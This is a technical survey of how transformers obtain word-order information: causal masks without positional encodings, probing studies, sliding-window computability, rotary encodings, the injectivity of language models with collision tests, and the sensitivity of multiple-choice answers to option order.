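The claim can't hold for all weights. If W_V is zero in the first layer of a two-layer model, the first attention step adds nothing, and only the second layer combines information from different tokens. The last output then doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens. Such weights are rare, though. With a smooth activation such as the GELU, the difference between the last outputs for two given inputs is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero under random initialisation.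 So if one setting of the weights separates (a, b, c) from (b, a, c), almost all settings do.

The definition is also too strong because it covers all real-valued inputs. The second output has d numbers but would have to differ for every pair of tokens, and a pair takes 2d numbers to describe. As with short sums in the Deep Sets form, no continuous function can map these pairs to d numbers without collisions. The property makes sense only for a finite vocabulary, where there are finitely many inputs of each length.

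### Runs of one repeated token

Some inputs produce the same output whatever the weights are. One example is the strings "a", "aa" and "aaa", with no start token. At position t, the attention head takes a weighted average of t copies of the same value vector v, which is v, so every position gets the same attention output. The rest of the layer applies the same function at each position, so all positions hold equal vectors after every layer. The output is therefore the same after any string of one or more a's.

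A model of this kind cannot learn to write exactly five a's and then stop. If it always picks the most probable next token, it either stops after the first a or writes a's forever. If it samples, the chance of another a is the same after every a.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, conjecture that causal attention lets a model work out how many tokens precede each position. Without a start-of-text marker, no such model can do this while the text so far is one repeated token. This limit no longer applies once a different token appears. In "ab" and "aab", a's make up 1/2 and 2/3 of the tokens that the b can attend to, so its vector can differ between the two.

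The causal mask also separates strings that unmasked networks must merge because their proportions are equal. Let the first layer compute the share of a's up to each position and the second average the results:

```
string    share of a's so far        average
ab        1, 1/2                      0.750
aabb      1, 1, 2/3, 1/2              0.792
```

The limit on runs comes from the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. Irie concludes that linear transformers, which drop the softmax, behave like ordinary ones with respect to positional encodings. Runs are an exception, because without the softmax the output at position t of a run is t(k · q)v. This grows with t, so a linear attention layer can count the a's.

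### Recovering the position from a start marker

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that one causal layer can compute every token's position if the input begins with a marker. Their construction uses three coordinates of the token vectors. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 only for the marker, and the third starts at 0. The keys depend only on the first coordinate, so they are all equal, and position t gives weight 1/t to each of the t tokens it may attend to. The values are taken from the second coordinate, so their weighted sum is 1/t, which the head writes into the third coordinate.

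The feed-forward block then has to turn 1/t into t. This is the same inversion problem as in counting with an end marker, and solving it takes roughly √n hidden units for positions up to n. It also requires enough numerical precision. With three significant digits, 1/2000 and 1/2001 both round to 0.000500, so a network that stores numbers this coarsely can't recover exact positions in long texts.

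Once the vectors contain positions, later layers can make attention depend on distance. If the query at position t includes the entries (t, 1) and the key at position i includes (1, −i), their dot product includes the term t − i. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that in every layer after the first, the attention score can be the sum of a term that depends on content and a function of the distance.

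They consider the need for a marker harmless because the instructions at the start of a prompt can serve as one. This works if the instructions contain a token that never appears again, but a prompt made only of a's has no such token.

### Language models trained without positional encodings

These constructions show what weights could do, and experiments show that training finds something that works. Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, trained word-level models on about 800 million words of LibriSpeech, a text collection for speech recognition. They compared models with no positional encoding to models with the sinusoidal kind, which adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines for each position. The models without it had lower (better) perplexity at every depth they tried:

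```
test perplexity        12 layers    24 layers    42 layers
sinusoidal encoding       66.1         60.8         57.7
no encoding               63.4         59.2         56.8
```

The sentences averaged only 21 words, and the models used no context beyond the sentence, so this was an easy setting for tracking position.

The attention weights of the 24-layer model fit the two-layer account above. Without positional encodings, its first layer attended mostly to the newest word, though for some function words, such as "the", it attended to the start-of-sentence marker instead. The second and third layers averaged roughly evenly over everything so far. Layers 4 to 9 focused on a window of recent words, which requires information about which words are recent.

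Haviv and colleagues tested longer texts and more kinds of encoding. One set of models had 247 million parameters and took inputs of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Another had 1.3 billion parameters and took inputs of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. They used sinusoidal encodings, learned encodings with a trainable vector for each position, and ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

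```
validation perplexity     none     learned    sinusoidal    ALiBi
WikiText-103              20.97     20.42       20.16       19.71
the Pile                  13.10     13.05       12.93       12.51
```

The models without encodings always did slightly worse, in contrast to the speech result. On the Pile, the gap to learned encodings was only 0.05. The gap to ALiBi shrank from 2.21 to 0.59 as the models grew from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but widened from 0.33 to 0.81 as the text grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. So the mask is an almost complete replacement for an encoding that labels absolute positions, but a weaker one for an encoding that favours recent tokens.

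In the same comparison, an unmasked model in the style of BERT, which predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, had a perplexity of about 4 with any of the encodings and 147.18 without one. It fails without an encoding, as the theory predicts, because it cannot detect token order. The causal models' success without encodings is therefore due to the mask.

To check that the causal model relied on order, Haviv and colleagues picked a random token in a text, shuffled the tokens before it and measured the loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11. Shuffled text is unlike the training data, which could account for part of the rise, but the loss would hardly have changed if the model had used only the set of earlier words.

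Three-digit addition is a cleaner test, because an order-blind network cannot do it. Zuo and Guerzhoy trained a six-layer causal model on it, which averaged 99.59% accuracy without positional encodings and 100% with learned ones. Removing the residual connections from the fourth layer cut accuracy to 69.13% without encodings, while the model with encodings still scored 99.75%. Zuo and Guerzhoy suspect that residual connections help keep information about token k at position k, but say they have no definitive evidence.

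### Texts longer than those in training

A transformer without positional encodings might generalize better to unfamiliar lengths. Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, trained small translation-style transformers to copy sentences of 5 to 12 words and tested them on sentences of up to 30. The model with absolute positional encodings had learned that the 13th token is always the end of the sentence, and it never produced a longer one. The model with only a causal mask handled longer sentences better, though it also got worse at the greatest lengths.

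Kazemnejad and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They trained models with about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and parity. For the tasks they generated themselves, training used lengths up to 20 and testing went up to 40. Nearly all models did almost perfectly at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the models without encodings had the best average rank over the ten tasks. The best explicit encoding was the one from the T5 language model, which adds a learned number to each score depending on distance. Absolute and rotary encodings did poorly. (Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.)

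The method with the best average rank can still have low accuracy. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes length generalization without position encodings as "extremely weak", since it extends only from lengths of about 20 to about 40, though this is slightly better than with explicit encodings. The paper tries to extend the range by rescaling, either uniformly or separately for each attention head.

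Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined which positional encoding the models trained without one most resembled. For each layer, they compared the attention weights of two models and recorded the distance between the two most similar heads. The models without encodings were closest to those with T5's relative encoding and furthest from those with absolute and rotary encodings. This is indirect evidence that training tends towards distances between tokens instead of position numbers, even though the theorem allows both.

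### How the vectors come to contain positions

Haviv and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's position from its vector. At the first layer of the model without positional encodings, the probes did no better than random guessing. Within four layers, that model held more position information than the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers it matched the model with learned encodings. The probes were less accurate for tokens later in the text. Two teams have since proposed explanations of where this information is located.

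The first is the size of the vectors. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analysed an untrained model with random weights. Its attention scores are so small that the attention weights are nearly equal, so position m averages m unrelated vectors. The more vectors it averages, the shorter the result, because their entries partly cancel. The variance of the entries is d²σ⁴/m, where d is the embedding dimension and σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With their settings of d = 768 and σ = 0.02, this is about 0.094/m.

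This signal survives layer normalisation because the residual connection adds the attention output to the token's own vector, and rescaling the sum to a standard size preserves the ratio between the two. The token's own vector has variance σ² = 0.0004 at every position, while the variance of the attention output shrinks as 0.094/m. The attention output therefore dominates the sum early in the text, the two are equal near position 236, and the token's own vector dominates later. The curve 1/m also flattens out, which may be why probes lose accuracy on later positions.

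After training, the lowest layer of a full language model still showed the predicted decrease, but the higher layers did not follow it closely.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) attributes position information instead to the angles between vectors. The vectors at positions 4 and 5 are similar because they average almost the same tokens, while those at positions 4 and 20 share much less. If the token vectors are unrelated and equal in length, and the attention weights are equal, the cosine similarity of positions s and t, with s before t, is √(s/t). That gives 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, 0.82 for 4 and 6, and 0.45 for 4 and 20.

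They trained six-layer models without encodings on four tasks that need order: addition, reversing a number, finding a digit in a sequence (indexing), and describing how a sequence had been rearranged (ordering). A score recorded how often a vector was more similar to a nearer earlier vector than to a more distant one, with about 0.5 expected by chance. They applied a matching score to the variances, to see how well these put the positions in order. In the last layer of the trained models the results were:

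```
                   addition    reversal    indexing    ordering
similarity           0.85        0.83        0.83        0.76
variance             0.51        0.63        0.85        0.43
```

Similarity keeps its order much better than variance on three of the four tasks. A probe given the similarity between each vector and the last one also predicted positions better than a probe given the variance in almost all layers. Neither quantity determined positions exactly, yet the models solved most of the tasks nearly perfectly, so Zuo and colleagues conclude that neither account is likely to be the full explanation.

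In the idealised case, the two accounts describe the same effect. If positions s and t each average unrelated unit vectors with equal weights, the dot product of the two averages is 1/t, where t is the later position. Setting s = t gives the shrinking squared length, 1/t, and dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity, √(s/t). The share of a start marker is also 1/t. All three signals come from averaging over a context that grows by one token at a time, and training can combine them in any way. Both accounts assume that the tokens differ. In a run of identical tokens, the averages don't shrink and all the similarities are 1, as the argument about runs requires. Neither team changed the sizes or angles inside a working model to see whether its answers changed, so it remains open which signal trained models use.

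### What a causal mask can compute

Jiang and colleagues extend their chain-of-thought theorem from counting properties to letter-bounded languages, whose strings consist of a block of a's, then a block of b's and so on. The causal mask lets a head detect violations of this order by checking at each a whether a b has already occurred.

They also show that this does not extend to all languages. Their proofs use C-RASP, the language of equal-weight counts, and C-RASP programs with a causal mask cannot recognise palindromes, even with a chain of thought. Later positions depend on the first half of a string only through the program's counts, each of which is at most the length of that half. A program with five counts can therefore distinguish at most 51⁵, or about 345 million, first halves of 50 letters, but there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, such halves over a two-letter alphabet. Two different halves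 u and u′ must then produce the same counts, so when the same letters follow them, the program computes the same values at every later position, including in the chain of thought. It therefore gives the same answer for u followed by its mirror image, which is a palindrome, and for u′ followed by the mirror image of u, which is not.

Jiang and colleagues restore full computing power by adding relative positional encodings. Five years earlier, Bhattamishra and colleagues had proved that transformers with a causal mask and no positional encodings are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can. The two results are consistent because the networks have different memories. The network of Bhattamishra and colleagues passes vectors with unlimited precision from one step to the next, so a single number can hold the whole first half of a string, whereas a C-RASP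 chain of thought passes on only tokens from a finite list.

Their network has to read its input one token at a time, without any position numbers to look up. At step t it computes the share of each token type among the first t tokens and compares it with the shares one step earlier. Only the type that has just arrived has a larger share:

```
text so far     share of a    share of b    what rose
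#                  0             0
# a               1/2            0             a
# a b             1/3           1/3            b
# a b b           1/4           1/2            b
```

The network then attends to all tokens of that type. They have identical vectors, so their average is the required vector. The start symbol # is essential because without it the share of a would be 1 throughout "aaa", and no token's share would rise.

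### A sliding window reveals the token that left

A long chain of thought can outgrow the context window, the text that a model can attend to. One remedy is a sliding window, which drops the oldest token whenever a new one comes in. In *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, Li, Mao and Teng (2026) ask what a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask can do in this setting. Its output can depend only on the newest token and on how many times each token appears in the rest of the window, but which token leaves next depends on the order in which they came in.

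They first study an abstract machine with a finite number of internal states that can read only whether each count in its window is odd or even. It imitates a Post machine, a simple computer whose memory is a queue. At each step, a Post machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and, depending on that symbol and its own state, adds one or two symbols at the back. Post machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

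The difficulty is to learn which symbol was at the front, since the window has no front that the machine can look at. The machine instead remembers the parities of the whole queue from before the front symbol left. Removing one symbol flips exactly one parity, and the flipped parity names the symbol. In this example a parity of 1 means an odd count, and the rule for reading a 1 is to add 0 and 1 at the back:

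```
queue            parity of 0s, 1s    front removed    parity of 0s, 1s    what left
1 0 0 1 1             0, 1           0 0 1 1               0, 0             a 1
0 0 1 1 0 1           1, 1           0 1 1 0 1             0, 1             a 0
```

The queue 0 1 0 1 1 has the same counts as the queue in the top row, so the two look the same at this step. At the next step, though, the parity of the 0s would flip only for 0 1 0 1 1.

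Comparing full counts would work equally well, but the machine has to store the earlier values, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't store counts that grow without limit. Parities take one bit for each type of symbol.

In the transformer version, each token carries a symbol, a label for the machine's state and one further bit. The newest token therefore holds the memory, which the residual connection passes to the output. For a Post machine with ten states and four symbols, the construction uses 16,050 different tokens. A single attention head gives equal weight to every token in the window, so it computes the share of each symbol. One marker token in the window lets the network convert these shares into counts, as an end marker does. When the marker slides out of the window, its share drops to zero and the network writes a new one.

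The extra bit tells the software that runs the model whether to drop the oldest token or keep it, which lets the window grow. The theorem would be false if the window couldn't grow, because a model that picks its next token deterministically, with a fixed-length window and a finite vocabulary, has finitely many possible windows and must eventually stop or repeat itself. The simulation is also slow. A Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of memory needs on the order of t times s tokens, because the queue must rotate fully before a symbol returns to the front. Li and colleagues leave open whether removing positional encodings makes some such slowdown unavoidable.

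They present their theorem as the first proof of this kind without positional information. An earlier proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues also uses no positional encodings, but it relies on a causal mask, hard attention and unlimited precision. The new construction uses ordinary softmax attention and no mask.

### The parity step

The construction requires the network to compute the parity of a count in a single pass, which no fixed softmax transformer without positional encodings can do for windows of every length. The one-layer bound of Kozachinskiy and colleagues also counts against the construction, which has a single attention layer. Li and colleagues write that the feed-forward block recovers the parities, given numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the window length, but they do not build that step from ReLU units. They treat it as a question of precision and cite Kozachinskiy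 and colleagues as studying parity under different assumptions.

In exact arithmetic, precision is not the obstacle. A fixed block of ReLU units can only draw a curve with a fixed number of bends, while parity goes up and down once for every two counts. A block that grows with the window can compute it by folding. To find the parity of a whole number from 0 to 16, subtract 8 and take the absolute value, then do the same with 4, 2 and 1:

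```
13  →  5  →  1  →  1  →  0     odd
 6  →  2  →  2  →  0  →  1     even
```

The numbers 8, 4 and 2 are even, so those folds do not change the parity, and the last fold turns the parity into a 0 or a 1. Each fold takes two ReLU units, one for each side of the absolute value. Each additional fold doubles the range of counts covered, so 20 folds are enough for a window of a million tokens. Recovering the count from the shares also takes a block that grows with the window.

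So the result about the abstract machine stands, and for any limit on the window length, some transformer without positional encodings can imitate that machine. A single transformer of fixed size would need an operation that ReLU units and exact arithmetic do not provide to imitate it for windows of every length. Li and colleagues mention one candidate, arithmetic that wraps around, in which 1 + 1 gives 0 and a sum is automatically a parity.

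The network might instead spread the parity computation over several tokens, as Jiang and colleagues' chain of thought does by repeatedly subtracting 2. But those tokens would also enter and later leave the window, so the proof would have to track them too.

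## Positional encodings and the separation of all prompts

Most transformers get word order from a positional encoding, even if they also have a causal mask. The simplest kind, an absolute encoding, adds a vector p_i to the vector of the token at each position i. This changes only the input, so the proof of permutation equivariance still applies to the attention and feed-forward blocks.

### Order becomes part of the data

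Tsai and colleagues describe the input to such a network as a set of pairs, each containing a token and its position:

```
dog bites man    (dog, 1)  (bites, 2)  (man, 3)
man bites dog    (man, 1)  (bites, 2)  (dog, 3)
```

If E is the matrix of position vectors, then T(P(X + E)) = P T(X + E), so shuffling the word-position pairs still only shuffles the outputs. Swapping two different words while the positions stay fixed gives PX + E, which is a different collection of pairs. The 1,024 ten-letter strings over a and b form only 11 orbits without positions, but each string gives a different collection once positions are attached.

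This works only if the sum of a token vector and a position vector reveals both parts. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the encoding adds 0, 1 and 2 to the three positions in turn:

```
order 1, 2, 0     1+0   2+1   0+2     gives 1, 3, 2
order 2, 0, 1     2+0   0+1   1+2     gives 2, 1, 3
```

Both orders give the collection {1, 2, 3}, so an unmasked network with an averaging readout gives the same output for both. If the vectors are random, such coincidences have probability zero.

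The sinusoidal encoding uses d/2 frequencies, which fall from 1 to about 1/10,000. For each frequency ω, position i gets the two coordinates sin(ωi) and cos(ωi). No two positions share a vector, because at ω = 1 these coordinates mark the point at an angle of i radians on a circle, and two different whole numbers never differ by a multiple of 2π. The dot product of the encodings p_i and p_j is the sum of cos(ω(i − j)) over the frequencies, which depends only on the distance between the positions, so an attention head can compute distances from absolute positions.

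Cirrincione proves that, under three conditions, learned position vectors are all distinct at a global minimum of the loss. One condition is that swapping the tokens at any two positions raises the expected loss. The published proof asserts its last step without deriving it, but for an unmasked network with an averaging readout, this condition alone implies that the vectors are distinct. If p_i and p_j were equal, swapping the tokens at i and j would leave the collection of token-plus-position sums unchanged, so the loss could not rise. The condition therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem also requires the loss to grow without limit as the position vectors get longer, which guarantees that a minimum exists. Networks with a final layer normalisation don't meet this requirement, because the normalisation keeps the loss bounded.

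### Relative and rotary encodings

Relative encodings change the attention scores and leave the token vectors alone. The simplest version adds a learned number b(i − j) to the score of tokens i and j. Shifting the positions from 1, 2, 3 to 101, 102, 103 has no effect on the scores, because every difference i − j stays the same. Reordering the tokens does have an effect, because "dog" comes one place before "bites" in "dog bites man" and one place after it in "man bites dog".

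This requires b to depend on direction as well as distance. If b depends only on how far apart two tokens are, reversing the text leaves every score unchanged. An unmasked network with an averaging readout then gives the same output for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Rotary encodings split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the position. If the query at i turns through iθ and the key at j through jθ, the angle between them changes by (i − j)θ. The dot product depends only on the two lengths and this angle. For example, let θ be 30°, and let a query and a key of length 1 point at 0° and 30° before rotation:

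```
position of the key       angle between them     score
one before the query              0°             1
same position                    30°             0.87
one after the query              60°             0.5
```

The head favours the previous token, and the scores are the same at position 5 as at position 500.

Tsai and colleagues compared several ways of adding position on German-to-English translation and on predicting the next word in WikiText-103. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

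```
how position enters the scores                BLEU      perplexity

(higher better)  (lower better)
vector added to the token's vector           33.98          30.97
learned table of relative positions          34.12          27.56
relative encoding of Transformer-XL          33.62          24.10
separate score for the position vectors      34.71          24.28
```

The encoding method mattered little for translation but a lot for next-word prediction, where the added vector did no better than no encoding, which gave 30.92. This is presumably because the causal mask already provides some information about order.

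They also tested whether the values should contain position information. Leaving it out gave slightly better results in all eight comparisons, and relative and rotary encodings usually do leave it out. Position then affects only the attention weights, so in theory, without a start marker, these models cannot distinguish runs of one repeated token that differ only in length, just as a causal model with no encoding cannot. For example, a rotary model gives "a" and "aa" the same last vector for every choice of parameters, with or without a mask. Absolute encodings avoid this because they change the token vectors themselves.

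### What bidirectional models lost without positions

In 2019, Tsai and colleagues removed the positional encodings from a German-to-English translation model in stages. With all its encodings, the model scored 34.71 BLEU. Without them in the decoder's self-attention, which has a causal mask, it scored 34.49. Without any encodings, it scored 14.47, because the encoder has no mask and so receives the German words without their order. The score probably stayed above zero because the words alone convey much of the content and the masked decoder can still produce English in a normal order.

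In 2022, Haviv and colleagues tested BERT-style models, which predict hidden words, with and without positional encodings. The models had a perplexity of about 4 with the encodings and 147.18 without them. A perplexity of 147 corresponds to choosing among 147 equally likely words.

Part of this loss follows from the symmetry. The same mask token replaces every hidden word, and a network that ignores token order gives equal tokens equal vectors, so it must make the same prediction for every hidden word in the passage. If the masks cover 15 different words, the probabilities it assigns to those words come from one distribution and add up to at most 1, so their geometric mean is at most 1/15. The perplexity on those words is therefore at least 15, even if the network identifies exactly which words are missing.

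More masks should therefore make positions more important. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) found this in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* by varying the number of masked tokens. Their models without positional encodings could not reconstruct word order from the words that occurred together.

### Heads that follow content and heads that follow position

A positional encoding makes order available, but individual heads may not use it. Urrutia and colleagues define the two extremes exactly, based on how the scores for the query at the last position change when the earlier tokens are reordered. A head acts positionally on an input if each position keeps its score whichever token stands there. It acts symbolically, or by content, if each token keeps its score wherever it stands.

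A head can do both only if it gives all the earlier tokens equal scores. To see why, write a(k, j) for the score that token k would have at position j. The scores of two tokens in their own places differ by

```
a(j, j) − a(k, k)  =  [a(j, j) − a(k, j)]  +  [a(k, j) − a(k, k)]
```

The first bracket is the change in score when the token changes at a fixed position, and it is zero for a positional head. The second is the change in score when a fixed token changes position, and it is zero for a symbolic head. Urrutia and colleagues show that the variance of the scores is at most the sum of the average squares of these two changes. A head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic therefore has nearly uniform attention.

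They also prove that if the head of a one-layer, one-head model acts symbolically on an input, the model's output stays the same under every reordering that leaves the last token in place. Such a model cannot solve the index task, in which the last token is a number and the answer is the symbol at that position. For example, "a b" and "b a" followed by the same number can have different answers but get the same output. The result holds for all attention scores, including rotary ones, because it requires only that the head act symbolically on that input.

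In the opposite task, each entry pairs a name with a number, and the model must find the number for a given name. Moving the entries doesn't change the answer, but a purely positional head still attends to the same positions, so it gets some inputs wrong.

Urrutia and colleagues gave a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They then swapped pairs of statements and recorded whether each head's attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the text (symbolic). Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic.

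The behaviour also depended on rotation speed. Slowly rotating coordinates gave symbolic behaviour, moderately fast ones gave positional behaviour, and the fastest gave nearly uniform attention in some heads. The slowest coordinate pair in Gemma turns by about 0.0001 radians per token, or 6° over 1,000 tokens, so its scores depend almost entirely on content.

Small trained models behaved the same way. With a single head and a single rotation angle, they failed on the index task when the angle was small and failed to find the number for a name when it was large. A third task, finding the last entry of a name that occurs twice, requires both content and position. The models could not do it with one angle, but they could with two if one was fixed at zero and the other was not too large.

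### One separating choice of weights is enough

Absolute encodings remove the symmetry that forces a transformer to represent different orderings of the same tokens identically. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that if the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability 1 the trained network gives any two different prompts within the context length different vectors at the last position. This holds even though attention averages vectors and layer normalisation discards their size, both of which could merge some prompts.

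The proof treats the squared distance between the last vectors of two fixed prompts as a function h(θ) of all the weights θ. With smooth activations, h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. As with the two-layer causal models, h is therefore zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, so finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts proves that almost all choices do.

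A toy model shows both cases. Let the state be the sum, over positions, of the token's number e times the position's number p:

```
state for "ab"  =  e_a p_1 + e_b p_2
state for "ba"  =  e_b p_1 + e_a p_2
difference      =  (e_a − e_b)(p_1 − p_2)
```

The difference is zero only if the two tokens or the two positions have the same number, which happens with probability zero for random weights. If the model has no position numbers, then p_1 = p_2, so the difference is zero for all weights.

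For a real transformer, the proof has to give weights that separate the prompts. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, all layers can have zero weights, so that the residual connections pass the input through unchanged. Giving the prompts' last tokens different embeddings, or their last positions different positional encodings, then separates the prompts.

If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, let i be the first position where they differ. A single head can separate them with a key that responds only to the position vector p_i, so that the last token puts nearly all its attention on position i, and a value that records whether the token there is the one from the first prompt. As printed, this construction fails if the second prompt's token at i equals the shared last token. For example, with "ba" and "aa", it assigns a and b the same vector.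 Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this. The construction works with or without a causal mask, because the last position can attend to all positions either way.

There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts. The weights that fail to separate a given pair have zero volume, so the union of these sets over all pairs also has zero volume.

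Training preserves the result. A gradient step takes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. It could create collisions with positive probability only by mapping a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume. This can happen only where the determinant of the step's derivative matrix is zero. The determinant is also analytic, so it is enough to find one point where it is not zero. At θ = 0 it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target. Since ‖w‖ < 1, the determinant is positive for every step size below 1, the range the theorem allows.

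von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer and to optimisers such as Adam. Clipping and low-precision updates remain outside it, and so, strictly speaking, do ReLU networks, because the ReLU is not analytic. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends it from internal vectors to the model's next-token probabilities, since the last step that produces them is analytic too.

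The theorem's model has learned absolute position vectors, which the proof uses to separate prompts of different lengths. Rotary models need a separate argument, because without a start marker they give "a" and "aa" the same last vector for all weights. Many rotary models put a marker before every prompt. With the marker and two causal layers, some choice of weights separates prompts even without a positional encoding, as the constructions for causal masks show.

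### Why the argument fails without positions

An unmasked model without positional encodings is equivariant, so it gives "dog bites man" and "bites dog man" the same last vector for every θ. For this pair h is the zero function, and no initialisation or training can separate the two prompts. With an averaging readout, the same is true of any two orderings of the same tokens. The separating construction fails because, without position vectors, its keys can single out "dog" or "bites" but not the first position.

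von Strauss states the theorem as a dichotomy: on a given finite set of prompts, a model is either injective for almost all weights or for none. An order-blind model is in the second group as soon as the set contains two prompts that it must merge.

The analytic argument still holds for order-blind networks, because it applies to each pair of inputs separately. On a finite set of inputs, almost every network in a family therefore separates every pair that any network in the family can separate. For example, an unmasked transformer with a GELU activation, random weights and an averaging readout almost surely gives the 1,024 binary strings of length 10 exactly 11 different outputs, one per orbit. This network is untrained, so separating all prompts is much easier than using word order well.

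### Collision tests

The injectivity paper also searched for collisions in trained models. Its main test took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text corpus and Python code, and compared the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs. No pair came closer than the threshold of 10⁻⁶ that counted as a collision. The smallest distances were:

```
                     first layer    middle layer    last layer
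Llama-3.1-8B            0.001          0.129          0.620
Mistral-7B              0.002          0.187          1.274
Phi-4-mini              0.014          1.336          9.020
TinyStories-33M         0.029          1.434          2.793
```

A second set of figures in the paper gives 1.274 for the last layer of Llama and 1.136 for Mistral, so the exact minima are uncertain. Both sets are far above the threshold.

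A further test added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, compared the results, and again found no collisions. The paper reports 343 billion pairs per model. That fits Gemma 3, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, if only extensions of the same prompt are compared with each other. For GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives roughly 13 billion.

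Neither test was aimed at word order. Random documents are almost never reorderings of one another, and the second test compared prompts that differ only in their last token. Pairs such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would test more directly whether trained models keep different orderings well apart.

### Finite precision and vectors that nearly coincide

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store only finitely many values. The last vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible last vectors, so some of these prompts must share a vector exactly. The model accepts much longer inputs. Such a pair is hard to find by sampling, since 100,000 prompts cover almost none of the possibilities.

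For a given set of prompts, von Strauss shows how much the vectors can be rounded and still be guaranteed to stay distinct. If the two closest vectors are a distance m apart, moving every vector by less than m/2 cannot make any two equal. Rounding each of d coordinates to a multiple of δ moves a vector by at most √d·δ/2, so no two vectors can become equal if δ is below m/√d. For the last layer of Llama, where m is 0.620 and d is 4,096, this limit is about 0.0097. For the first layer, where m is 0.001, it is about 0.000016.

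In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when rounding the internal vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. The injectivity paper found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights changes the function that the model computes, while rounding the vectors can merge two of them directly. For the hardest pairs, von Strauss also found that the distance between vectors per differing token shrank as the prompts got longer.

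Giving each prompt a different vector also doesn't make the text easy to recover. The injectivity paper's algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilds a prompt one token at a time by testing which next token reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average, but it requires the vectors at every position. By the theorem, the last vector alone determines the prompt, but the paper leaves an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

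Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2, also using the vectors at every position. It adjusts a continuous vector until the model's output matches, then finds the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. In most errors, the right token was near the top of the candidate list. Errors occurred mainly on common function words, whose vectors lie close together, while the search recovered content words almost perfectly.

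## Tasks whose inputs have no natural order

A positional encoding gives a network the order of its tokens, which is a disadvantage when that order is meaningless. Many prompts contain lists in an arbitrary order, such as the answer options of a multiple-choice question, worked examples, documents from a search, or the rows and columns of a table. The order of the words within each item still matters.

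### How much the order changes answers

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. On questions with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answer was under the best letter than when it was under the worst.

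They also measured the flip rate, the share of questions for which the chosen option changes between rotations. It fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this relation is arithmetic, because a question that flips gets at least one wrong answer. With four options and 98% accuracy, at most 4 × 2% = 8% of questions can flip. The relation also held where this cap had no effect, and flips were most common when a model gave its two leading options nearly equal probabilities.

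Strong models therefore look stable on tests they have nearly mastered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options of law-school admission questions once and found that leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, while small models changed theirs on 25% to 30%. On medical questions, *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that specialised medical models changed their answers 59.1% of the time on average. Some variation comes from random sampling, but *Medmarks* (2026) found that Grok 4's scores on one small medical test varied more when the options were reordered than when it answered the same prompt again.

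Long lists make the problem worse. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied models that choose from a given list in a single pass, for example to route a document or pick a software tool. They counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order they tried. On MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, all ten models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy by this measure. On a test of sorting customer requests, OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. Part of that increase comes from the measure itself, because they tried as many orders as there were options, which gave the model more chances to fail on longer lists.

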